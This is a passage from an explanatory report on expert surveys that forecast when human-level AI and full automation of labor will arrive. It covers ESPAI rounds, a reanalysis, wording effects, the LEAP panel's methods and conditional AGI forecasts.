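Other answers fit badly because a gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two points but usually not three. Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The worst errors were always at the 10% or 90% point, never at the 50% point. These errors had little effect on the group's combined curve, which hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points.

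The last step is a linear pool, the plain mean of all the fitted curves. For HLMI, that mean reaches 50% in 2047.

### Results from 2016 to 2024

The first three rounds gave these results:

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In every round, researchers put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI, although the two definitions describe nearly the same achievement.

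The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next 14 months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger shift, since among respondents who named years for fixed probabilities, a shift that large would occur about once in 10,000 times if opinion had not changed. The wider pool of conferences in 2023 does not seem to explain it either, because the 58% of respondents who had published at the two original conferences gave answers very similar to those of the full sample.

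The year with a 10% chance of HLMI changed much less, from 2029 to 2027. The FAOL date moved from 2136 to 2164 and then to 2116. The published years also depend on small decisions by the analysts. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) first gave 2059 as the HLMI date for that round, but later changes to the code and data cleaning made it 2060.

AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, when the answers were 21 months old. The report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, has the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests another move toward earlier dates. Benjamin Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026, although the median respondent had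 not expected it to solve one like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054.

### The spread behind 2047

The pooled HLMI curve from 2023 reaches 10% in 2027, 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. It takes 16 years to climb from 20% to 50% and another 63 to reach 80%. The curve is far from symmetrical around the median, so a reader who knows only the median might misjudge how likely HLMI is to come twenty years early or twenty years late.

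The next table shows how far the raw answers differed among respondents who named a number of years for each probability of HLMI. The early answer is the 15th percentile and the late answer is the 85th, so the middle 70% of answers lie between them.

| Chance of HLMI | Early answer | Median answer | Late answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 years | 5 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 7 years | 20 years | 50 years |
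| 90% | 15 years | 50 years | 100 years |

The middle 70% of respondents gave dates from 2030 to 2073 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). For a 90% chance, the early end of the range was 2038, which is sooner than the late end for a 10% chance. Some researchers therefore expected HLMI to be almost certain before others gave it even a 10% chance.

Answers to the other question format varied just as widely. The median probability of HLMI within 20 years was 30%, and the middle 70% of answers ranged from 4% to 75%. At least 15% of respondents gave HLMI no chance of arriving within 10 years, while another 15% gave it a 50% chance or more.

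Respondents disagreed even more about FAOL. Adamczewski plotted the probability that each respondent's fitted curve gave for particular years. For 2040 and 2060, the large majority of these probabilities were very low and a few were high. For 2080 and 2100, they formed two clusters, one near zero and one near 100%, so an average of about 50% for such a year would match almost no one's opinion. The HLMI answers were also skewed, but they never split into two clusters.

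Many respondents may not have realized how unusual their forecasts were. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI. Of these, 44% said "not much", 46% said a moderate amount and only 10% said a lot.

### The narrow band on the published chart

The chart that Grace and colleagues published shows the pooled HLMI curve with a thin shaded band, which is a 95% confidence interval for the average. The band shows how much the average might have differed if chance had picked other researchers from the same population, so its thinness doesn't mean that researchers nearly agree. It comes from a technique called the bootstrap, in which the analyst draws 1,714 respondents at random from the actual 1,714, allowing repeats, and averages their curves. After many such draws, the analyst marks the range that holds the middle 95%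 of the averages for each year.

The 95% band around the average forecast can be narrow even when respondents disagree completely. Suppose 857 of the respondents were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2050 and the other 857 were certain that it would not. The average probability would be 50%, with a standard error of 0.5 / √1,714, or 1.2 percentage points. The 95% band would run from 47.6% to 52.4%, and every respondent would be more than 47 points outside it. Four times as many respondents would make the band half as wide, but the two groups would still disagree just as much.

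The bootstrap also treats the respondents as a random sample of researchers. If the people who ignored the invitation hold different views, collecting more replies from the same kinds of people who already responded would narrow the band without correcting the estimate.

Grace and colleagues explain the confidence interval band correctly and plot a random selection of individual curves beside it, which gives a rough impression of the disagreement. To measure the disagreement, Adamczewski replaced the confidence interval with a band showing the middle half of respondents' probabilities in each year. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would have covered almost the whole chart.

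### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski merged the answers about HLMI and FAOL, giving each question equal weight, and took the median of the respondents' probabilities instead of the mean. These two changes substantially affect the headline dates. The table compares the result with Adamczewski's rerun of the published method. That rerun gives a FAOL median of 2110, six years earlier than the published figure.

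| Answers and pooling rule | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The merged forecast combines two sets of answers whose medians differ by more than sixty years, yet it takes only 55 years to rise from 20% to 80%, compared with 79 years for HLMI alone. The range is narrower because the forecast is pooled by taking the median instead of the average, which removes a good deal of probability from both the early and the late years. By 2047, the averaged curves reach 50% for HLMI and between 10% and 20% for FAOL, so weighting them equally would give 30% to 35%, while Adamczewski's median curve is just below 20%. By 2110, equal averaging would give 65%, while the median curve has already passed 80%.

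The middle half of respondents gave answers ranging from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103, a disagreement that the median doesn't show.

Adamczewski rated each change by its effect and by how likely it was to be an improvement. Confidence was very high for showing the range of answers, high for the flexible curves, and moderate for merging the two questions. The flexible curves made almost no difference. The switch to the median made a large difference, so the dates of 2048 and 2103 depend heavily on it, even though Adamczewski's confidence in it was very low, the lowest for any of the changes.

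The case for merging the two forecasts is that if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. Treating the forecasts as separate requires explaining why the same profession expects the two milestones more than sixty years apart. But respondents may have read the questions differently. For example, they may have considered physical work only when asked about occupations. Also, only the HLMI question assumed that science would continue without disruption. If respondents had different events in mind, the merged curve doesn't show when they expected either one.

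Adamczewski's practical argument for merging is that readers will remember only one number anyway, and reporting two lets them pick the one they like. To test this, Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Seven of them quoted a date for HLMI or FAOL. One gave both, and the other six gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier of the two. Seven articles is a small sample.

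Adamczewski recommends summarizing the forecast in one sentence by giving the years when it reaches a 20% and an 80% chance, 2048 and 2103, instead of the median year. This is better because readers can see at once that the forecast spans decades. But the years still depend on the analyst's choices. Using the published HLMI curve would give 20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110, and a government could reasonably respond to those dates with more urgency. Adamczewski also offers a shorter version, that full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. This is less useful for planning because it omits the one in five chance of an earlier date.

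### Other samples, other answers

The people invited to a survey can matter as much as the analysis. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports on a public forecasting survey open from the end of November 2024 to January 20, 2025, overlapping with ESPAI's fourth round. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the 421 respondents, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% by 2040.

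Those figures are shares of people, so they don't mean a 50% chance of HLMI by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2040. Like any summary of medians, they leave out each person's own uncertainty.

A hypothetical example with ten forecasters shows how large the error can be. At the start of 2025, five of them have a median forecast of 5 years until HLMI, four have a median of 15 years and one has a median of 40. Half of the group therefore expects HLMI by 2030 and 90% expects it by 2040, as in the real survey. Each forecast is lognormal with a standard deviation of 1 in logs, like those in the earlier pooling example. Their average probability of HLMI is 31% by 2030 and 65% by 2040, and it reaches 90% only around 2072. ESPAI avoids this problem by collecting three points from each person, so its pooled curve includes each respondent's uncertainty as well as the disagreement among them.

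Employees of AI companies also expect faster progress than outsiders do. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults and the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The staff may know more about what is coming, but people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to join such a company, or working there may make them more optimistic. Comparing the percentages can't separate these explanations. More than half of the staff also thought AI could handle at least 80% of the work in their own jobs by 2030, while only 5% of American workers thought so about theirs. Part of that gap must come from differences between the two groups' jobs.

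Samples chosen in different ways sometimes agree more closely. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 about a less demanding version of HLMI. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040 among participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence, 2048 among participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among both members of the Greek AI association and a group of the most-cited AI authors. The medians span ten years, while the standard deviation within each group was between 110 and 200 years. A few very distant dates inflate those standard deviations, but answers still varied much more within groups than between them.

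None of these samples represents experts in general. ESPAI has the advantage that outsiders can check its population by looking up who published at a given conference. The public survey drew people interested enough in AI forecasting to fill it in. They may be better informed about the question, but nobody can say which larger group they represent, so their median should not be presented as the opinion of AI researchers.

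### What a single round can establish

When a new survey round gives a different date, researchers may have changed their minds, or different researchers may have answered. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues resurveyed people who had taken part in ESPAI in 2016 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). These respondents' combined date for a 50% chance of HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. Yet the next ESPAI round, in 2022, gave 2060, almost the same as in 2016. Because the samples were separate, we can't tell whether opinion swung back after 2019 or the 2022 respondents were already more inclined to expect early arrival.

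A single round also does little to identify the better forecasters. ESPAI includes 39 nearer-term tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, and some of those forecasts can already be checked against events. But each respondent forecast only four tasks, far too few to justify giving anyone's HLMI forecast extra weight.

ESPAI is much stronger evidence of what researchers believed at the time. In October 2023, AI researchers disagreed about whether human-level AI was close or many decades away. At least 15% of those asked for a date gave HLMI an even chance within seven years, and at least 15% thought an even chance would take 50 years or more. AI Impacts argues that such guesses are worth collecting because governments already bet on the future when they decide whether to rush or regulate a technology, and the estimates of many informed people are often better than one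 official's unstated guess. It also advises treating the results as rough estimates and not acting on the exact numbers. An official who quotes 2047 today should add that the forecast dates from October 2023, and that researchers surveyed only fourteen months earlier had said 2060.

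## Experiments on how the wording of a question moves the answer

The published HLMI date of 2047 combines two quite different results, one from the ESPAI respondents who named years and one from those who gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues assigned these formats at random, so the two groups should have held much the same opinions. A gap between their answers too large to be chance must come from the format, so the survey is also a controlled experiment on wording.

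### Naming years or naming probabilities

Respondents who named years expected HLMI much sooner. Their median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years, a period within which the other group gave HLMI only a 30% chance. The medians in Adamczewski's tables of raw answers can be compared directly at two points:

| Chance of HLMI | Wait, among those who named years | Wait, among those who gave probabilities |
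|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 40 years |

Changing the question's format doubled both waits. In each column the 50% wait is four times the 10% wait, so the typical answer was proportionally about as uncertain in one format as in the other.

The pooled curves differ by the same factor of two. Grace and colleagues found that the average curve reached 50% after 17 years (2040, counting from 2023) for people who named years and after 34 years (2057) for people who gave probabilities. This gap is wider than the 13-year shift in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The shift was still real, since both rounds used both formats, and even the 34-year wait was shorter than the combined 37-year wait from 2022. People who named years also gave earlier dates in 2016 and 2022, so the gap between formats is very unlikely to be due to chance.

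Forecasts for single occupations show the effect too. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance that machines could fully replace retail salespeople by 2043 was 50%. Among those who instead named the year when the chance would reach 50%, 2043 was the 85th percentile, so a large majority named an earlier year. For FAOL, the medians can be compared only at a 10% chance, where the gap was smaller, at 40 years versus 50.

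Nobody has established why the format matters so much. Respondents may take the listed periods of 10, 20 and 40 years as a sign that a wait of decades is normal, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The formats also allow different answers. Respondents who name years have to say when HLMI becomes 90% likely, and may write down a date despite doubting that it will ever happen, while those who give probabilities can stop at 30% after 40 years and say nothing about later. A survey that listed 5, 10 and 20 years instead would help test the anchoring explanation, because anchoring should then lead to earlier answers.

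### Tasks or occupations

Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the pooled date much further, from 2047 to 2116. The gap appears in both formats. Among people who named years, the median wait rose from 20 years to 70. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years fell from 30% to 2%.

If an occupation is a set of tasks, full automation of labor (FAOL) should come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and its probability by any given year should be at least as high. Respondents as a group gave FAOL a far lower probability. The small differences between the definitions don't explain the gap. HLMI requires machines that can already do the work, while FAOL requires only that such machines could be built, which should make FAOL come earlier, if anything. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving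 on a jury.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. They write that it would seem to be a framing effect if the two terms refer to the same event, but they also point to differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question assumed that science would continue undisrupted. That assumption can explain only a small part of the gap, because a war or a ban would have to be very likely to add 69 years by itself.

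The order of the questions may better explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents forecast when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and forecast a date for it too. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached FAOL, which cannot arrive until the hardest occupation is automated. No such questions preceded the HLMI question, and its phrase "every task" may bring to mind the short, well-defined tasks on which researchers usually test AI. Respondents may also have thought that an occupation involves more than its separate tasks, such as keeping track of a project for months or taking responsibility for it, although "every task", read literally, includes doing the whole job.

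Another question in the survey gave a result much closer to the HLMI date. Researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extending that rate forward gives a median of 19 more years. This method doesn't account for any acceleration, and reaching human level in one area is easier than reaching it in all of them. The result is therefore only weak support for the earlier date, but it makes it harder to dismiss 2047 as a slip and treat 2116 as the researchers' considered view.

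### Shares of a panel and probabilities

Wording can also mislead the people who report a survey. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from LEAP, its repeated survey of AI experts. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that rarely solves hard problems in a new way. In the rapid scenario, it writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures. The experts forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. For the rapid scenario, the average forecast was 23% of panelists, which the institute's summary reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

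Critics objected that a share of people is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, for example, does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Let p be a forecaster's probability that progress will be rapid, a the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it were, and b the share who would choose it if it were not. Then:

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

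Very different beliefs can lead to the same answer:

| Chance of rapid progress (p) | Share choosing "rapid" if it is (a) | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not (b) | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 90% | 20% | 23% |
| 24% | 80% | 5% | 23% |
| 38% | 60% | 0% | 23% |

The expected share always equals the probability only if every panelist would recognize rapid progress when it happened and none would report it when it hadn't.

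Even then, forecasters might not report the expected share. Suppose a forecaster sees a 51% chance that progress will be so rapid that every panelist calls it rapid, and a 49% chance that it will be so slow that none do. The expected share is 51%, but the most likely share is 100%. The institute scores answers by squared error, so 51% is the best answer, but someone who reads the question literally could reasonably write 100%. At least one panelist later admitted misreading the question, and others probably misread it without noticing.

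The institute accepted the criticism. By early December it had changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It also agreed to clarify that panelists choose the closest of three descriptions. A world with less progress than the slow scenario would still count as "slow", so even if the forecasts were probabilities, they would not give the chance that a scenario happens as written.

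The institute asked about the panel because anyone can count the panelists' choices in 2030 and score the forecasts, whereas nobody can objectively settle which scenario came true. An experiment also supports asking people to forecast what others will say. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, a researcher at the institute, describes a trial with 1,500 members of the public. A third just gave their forecasts, a third were paid for accuracy, and a third predicted what a group of superforecasters would say. The last two groups did about equally well, and both did better than the first. But the third group predicted other people's forecasts, so their answers were on the same scale as a forecast of the event. The LEAP question asked for a share of votes, which is on a different scale.

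One critic also objected to the scenarios themselves, and thought that the slow scenario already assumed an implausible amount of progress and that offering nothing slower would pull answers upward. A LEAP report author replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Two people could therefore give the same percentage while disagreeing about what AI can do today. The dispute concerns one of 18 questions, so it doesn't affect most of the LEAP results. The spring 2026 question about AGI avoids the main error, since respondents give the probability that most panelists will agree that AGI exists.

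### A risk of 5%, or of 1 in 15 million

The largest known effect of this kind comes from the institute's 2023 study of existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). Alongside its main tournament for experts and superforecasters, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When asked for percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

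The institute then surveyed people from the same sample again, using a different format. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then gave their own estimates by filling in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. The median estimate for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than the original figure, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

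The experiment changed both the odds format and the list of examples, so it cannot show which of them mattered. A follow-up suggests that the examples did. Karger told 80,000 Hours that when the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. They may have been badly calibrated, or they may have used the lowest available number to mean "very unlikely". Asking for percentages can instead make estimates too high, because people seldom use values below 1%. Karger's example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said she was optimistic about AI and then put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

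*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people comparing odds written as "1 in X" may mistake a larger X for a larger risk. It recommends giving a number in more than one format. Surveys could do this by showing respondents that 5% means 1 in 20 before they submit an answer.

The lower estimate is not necessarily the biased one. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, to guess an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez said less than one in a million, then heard the chance of dying from lightning and changed the guess to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. The example improved this guess, but one guess about a well-recorded cause of death is weak evidence that examples improve forecasts of events that have never happened.

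At the time of the interview, the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. The effect on them is probably smaller, because they are more used to probabilities and many had already formed a view. But even an effect a thousand times weaker than the one on the public would change answers by a factor of 600. In the main tournament, the experts' median for extinction caused by AI was only eight times the superforecasters', at 3% against 0.38%. Both groups answered in percentages, though, so the format alone does not explain the difference between them.

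For forecasts of when AI will arrive, this finding matters most for the earliest dates. People are used to thinking about chances of 30% or 50%, but a 1% or 2% chance of transformative AI within a year is the kind of estimate that this experiment found to be sensitive to the question's wording. Governments should be wary of basing a decision on whether such a figure is 1% or 0.1%.

### Whether the experts have a forecast to report

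One interpretation of these experiments is that most respondents have no settled forecast and form one only when asked, based partly on how the question is worded. Few ESPAI respondents had thought much about the timing of smarter-than-human AI, which fits this interpretation. If it is right, the 2047 forecast reflects the wording of the questionnaire as well as the researchers' views.

ESPAI's published curve averages over the two question formats. Each format may push answers away from a real underlying opinion, but averaging recovers that opinion only if the two errors are roughly equal and opposite. Nothing in the data can show that they are, and both formats could give dates that are too early, or both too late. The average also depends on which formats the researchers included, and adding a third could change it.

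Averaging settles little when question formats produce answers as far apart as those in the risk experiment. The ordinary mean of 5% and 1 in 15 million is 2.5%, and their geometric mean is about 1 in 17,000. There is little reason to believe that either figure is what the respondents really thought.

The evidence fits something in between. Many respondents seem to have a rough opinion, such as "probably within a few decades", but no precise year or probability in mind, and the format affects how they turn that opinion into a number. If so, comparisons that keep the wording fixed should be more dependable than the numbers themselves. The shift to an earlier HLMI date in 2023 fits this pattern. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) provides a similar example on another topic. It split AI researchers and members of the public between a fixed-date and a fixed-probability format, and asked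 them to guess both groups' views on whether AI will have subjective experience. In both formats, each group guessed that the other expected it sooner.

Group averages can also be steady over time. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, researchers newly contacted in 2019 gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2060, close to the 2058 it reports for the 2016 survey. But according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the 2019 survey had reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, so much of its data is not directly comparable. The new wording could have hidden a real change of opinion, and could also have produced part of the 14-year delay in the forecasts of people who answered in both years.

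### How much of the spread comes from wording

Question format explains only a small part of the spread in HLMI dates. Among respondents who were all asked for years, the middle 70% of answers put a 50% chance of HLMI between 7 and 50 years away. If these waits are roughly lognormal, the variance of their logarithms is about 0.90. Adding a group of the same size and spread whose waits are twice as long would raise that variance by (ln 2 / 2)², or 0.12. The format would then account for about 12% of the total.

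Combining HLMI and FAOL increases the share of variance attributed to wording. For people who named years, the gap between medians of 20 and 70 years adds 0.39 to an average within-group variance of about 1.07, or about 27% of the total. If the format also doubled the waits for FAOL, the two effects would together make up roughly a third. This is a generous estimate of the effect of wording, because some respondents may really have believed that automating occupations takes longer than automating tasks.

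At least two thirds of the variance therefore lies between people who answered the same question in the same format. Wording cannot explain this variance, but not all of it is disagreement. If every researcher had the same vague opinion and wrote down whichever number between 10 and 40 years came to mind, the survey would show a wide spread even though they all held the same view. A difference between two people counts as disagreement only if it would persist when they answered again. The survey cannot separate lasting differences from passing ones, because each ESPAI respondent used one format throughout and answered only once. Separating them would require repeated answers from the same people to the same question.

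## Repeated panels that separate personal doubt from disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and sends the same experts a new survey about once a month. For many questions, the experts give a range as well as a best guess, so the institute can measure both how unsure each expert is and how much the experts disagree with one another. It can also repeat a question months later to see who has changed their mind.

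### Who is on the panel

Murphy and colleagues sought the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. The panel launched with 339 experts: 119 AI policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The computer scientists came mainly from lists of highly cited authors and of top-rated papers at leading conferences. The economists came from lists of leading authors on AI and technology, conferences on the economics of AI, and an existing panel of prominent American economists. The organizers found industry members among contributors to leading models and staff of well-funded AI companies, and policy members at think tanks and similar institutions. Members could also recommend qualified colleagues. Two separate groups, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public, answer the same questions.

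More than half of the experts work in policy or economics, so the panel's median does not represent the opinion of AI researchers, which ESPAI is designed to measure.

Of the roughly 4,000 people on the recruitment lists, 280 completed at least one survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, made up 28% of respondents but only 14% of those invited. Staff of leading AI laboratories were underrepresented, at 8% of respondents compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these and other known differences, and the results barely changed. Weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as a stronger interest in forecasting among those who responded.

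Members put more work into their answers than a quick questionnaire would require. The first three surveys had five or six questions each, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, while the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts earn $2,000 for a year and can win prizes for accuracy. Even so, 23% fewer experts completed the second survey than the first, and the number fell by only 4% for the third, so comparisons over time describe the people who stayed.

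### How much of the spread is disagreement

Murphy and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the three percentiles that each member gives for a numerical question. They use a beta distribution when the answer has a limit at both ends, as a percentage does, and a gamma distribution when it has only one limit. They then average the curves, using the survey weights, and split the variance of the result with the formula given earlier for the linear pool. Across questions of this type in the first three surveys, personal uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%.

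For example, the pooled forecast for the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and personal uncertainty accounts for 53% of its variance. Taking square roots of the two parts of the variance gives a standard deviation of about 16 points for a typical expert's own forecast and about 15 points for the experts' average expectations. If the experts came to agree on the average but kept their own doubts, the pooled standard deviation would fall only from 22 points to 16. With the overall split of 49% to 51%, ending every disagreement would narrow the typical pooled forecast by about 30%.

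The split varies by question. For work hours in 2025, personal uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variance, so disagreement mattered more for the later date. In contrast, when members forecast how much of the revenue from newly approved drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI, disagreement fell from 59% of the variance for 2027 to 52% for 2040. Experts still disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter expecting a share of 10% or less and another quarter expecting at least half.

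These shares are estimates that depend partly on the fitted curve. Half of each person's probability lies outside the two quartiles they gave, and the curve determines how far out it extends. If experts' ranges are too narrow, as they often are in other fields, the true share of personal uncertainty is higher than 49%. Some of the disagreement may also be misunderstanding. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in schools because members had read it in opposite ways, and there could be milder confusion about the remaining questions.

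### From a conditional date to an overall one

In its eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the two-part AGI question described earlier. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. For the year this happens, assuming it does, the median expert gave a median of 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. The superforecasters' median probability was also 80%, and their median year was 2047.

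For any year before 2100, the overall probability is the product of the two answers:

chance by year t = chance before 2100 × chance by year t, if it happens before 2100

As calculated earlier, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. A straight line between the published points gives a date of 2057 or 2058, and a lognormal curve through the points for 2050 and 2065 gives about 2056, so the choice of curve matters little.

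The late end of the range moves much further than the early end. An overall chance of 25% requires a conditional chance of 31.25%, which linear interpolation places in about 2042, three years after the published quartile. An overall chance of 75% requires a conditional chance of 93.75%, which comes somewhere between 2065 and 2100. The overall median is also sensitive to the chance that AGI arrives before 2100. The next table varies only that chance and keeps the conditional dates fixed.

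| Chance before 2100 | Conditional chance needed | Year when the overall chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 52.6% | about 2052 |
| 80% | 62.5% | about 2057 |
| 70% | 71.4% | about 2063 |
| 60% | 83.3% | after 2065 |
| Below 50% | More than 100% | Not before 2100 |

Other LEAP questions need the same care. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Assuming it happens by then, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it will come by 2035. Multiplying the two gives an overall chance of 31% by 2035.

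### Why the medians do not add up to one expert

The calculation above treats the panel's medians as if one person held them all, but perhaps nobody does. The expert who gave the median probability that AGI will arrive may not have given the median forecast of when it will arrive.

Suppose that three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 95%. Their chances that it comes by 2050, assuming it comes at all, are 20%, 50% and 90%, in some order. The two medians are 80% and 50%, as in LEAP, and multiplying them gives a 40% chance by 2050. But the median of the three experts' actual views depends on who gave which answer:

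| Answers paired (before 2100, then by 2050 if it happens) | Overall chances by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50%; 80% and 20%; 95% and 90% | 25%, 16%, 85.5% | 25% |
| 50% and 90%; 80% and 50%; 95% and 20% | 45%, 40%, 19% | 40% |
| 50% and 20%; 80% and 90%; 95% and 50% | 10%, 72%, 47.5% | 47.5% |

The published medians would be identical in all three cases. To get the right figure, an analyst has to multiply each person's two answers and then take the median.

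The three dates have the same problem, since the median 25th percentile and the median 75th percentile can come from different people. Murphy and colleagues warn that a range built this way is not an ordinary confidence interval, though it indicates how uncertain the forecasters were. The range from 2039 to 2065 is therefore a rough guide to one expert's uncertainty, and it would look the same whether the experts' medians were all close to 2050 or scattered over a century. If disagreement about AGI dates is about as large as each expert's own uncertainty, as it was on average in the first three surveys, a pooled range would be about 1.4 times as wide, at roughly 37 years instead of 26. This figure is only an illustration, because the average comes from questions on other topics.

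### Nine months of changing minds

The eighth survey also repeated a question from the first, in which members rated how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040. They used a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver that works roughly like the Richter scale for earthquakes. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade", and electricity is at level 8, a "technology of the century". Level 9 includes agriculture and the Industrial Revolution, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

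The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's answers barely changed. Of the participants, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% went up by more than one level, and 11% went down by more than one. The large moves mostly canceled out, so the average changed much less than some individual forecasts did.

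This result is some evidence that members hold lasting opinions rather than inventing a new answer each time. It isn't strong evidence, because one level is a big step on this scale. Credit cards and electricity are one level apart, and so are electricity and the Industrial Revolution. Someone could change their mind substantially and still count as stable.

Level 9 and above is close to the definition of transformative AI. In the 2026 survey, the experts on average gave it a 35% chance by 2040, up from 32% in 2025. The AGI medians imply a chance of about 22% by the same year. The two figures are compatible if some experts expect AI to transform society without meeting the panel's strict definition of AGI. Part of the gap may also arise because the first figure is an average and the second combines medians.

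The nine-month comparison covers the size of AI's effects, so it can't show how members' AGI dates have changed. The LEAP surveys that followed, from May to July 2026, covered AI's risks and benefits. 80,000 Hours found that every group of forecasters in its review had moved its AGI estimates earlier in recent years, but much of that evidence compares different people at different times.

### What rapid progress would do to the economy

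People can agree about when a capability will arrive and still disagree about what it will change. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated the two questions in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. They had contacted 4,866 experts, so those who took part were an unusually willing minority.

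Participants read descriptions of three levels of AI capability in 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. With rapid progress, AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks and cuts years of research to months or days. A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people, but participants could assume businesses would be slow to adopt it. The economists were asked which description a panel of experts would judge the best match, and on average they gave slow progress 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%.

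They then forecast the American economy twice, once overall and once on the assumption of each level of progress. The median forecasts for annual growth, averaged over the five years to the date shown, were:

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
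| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

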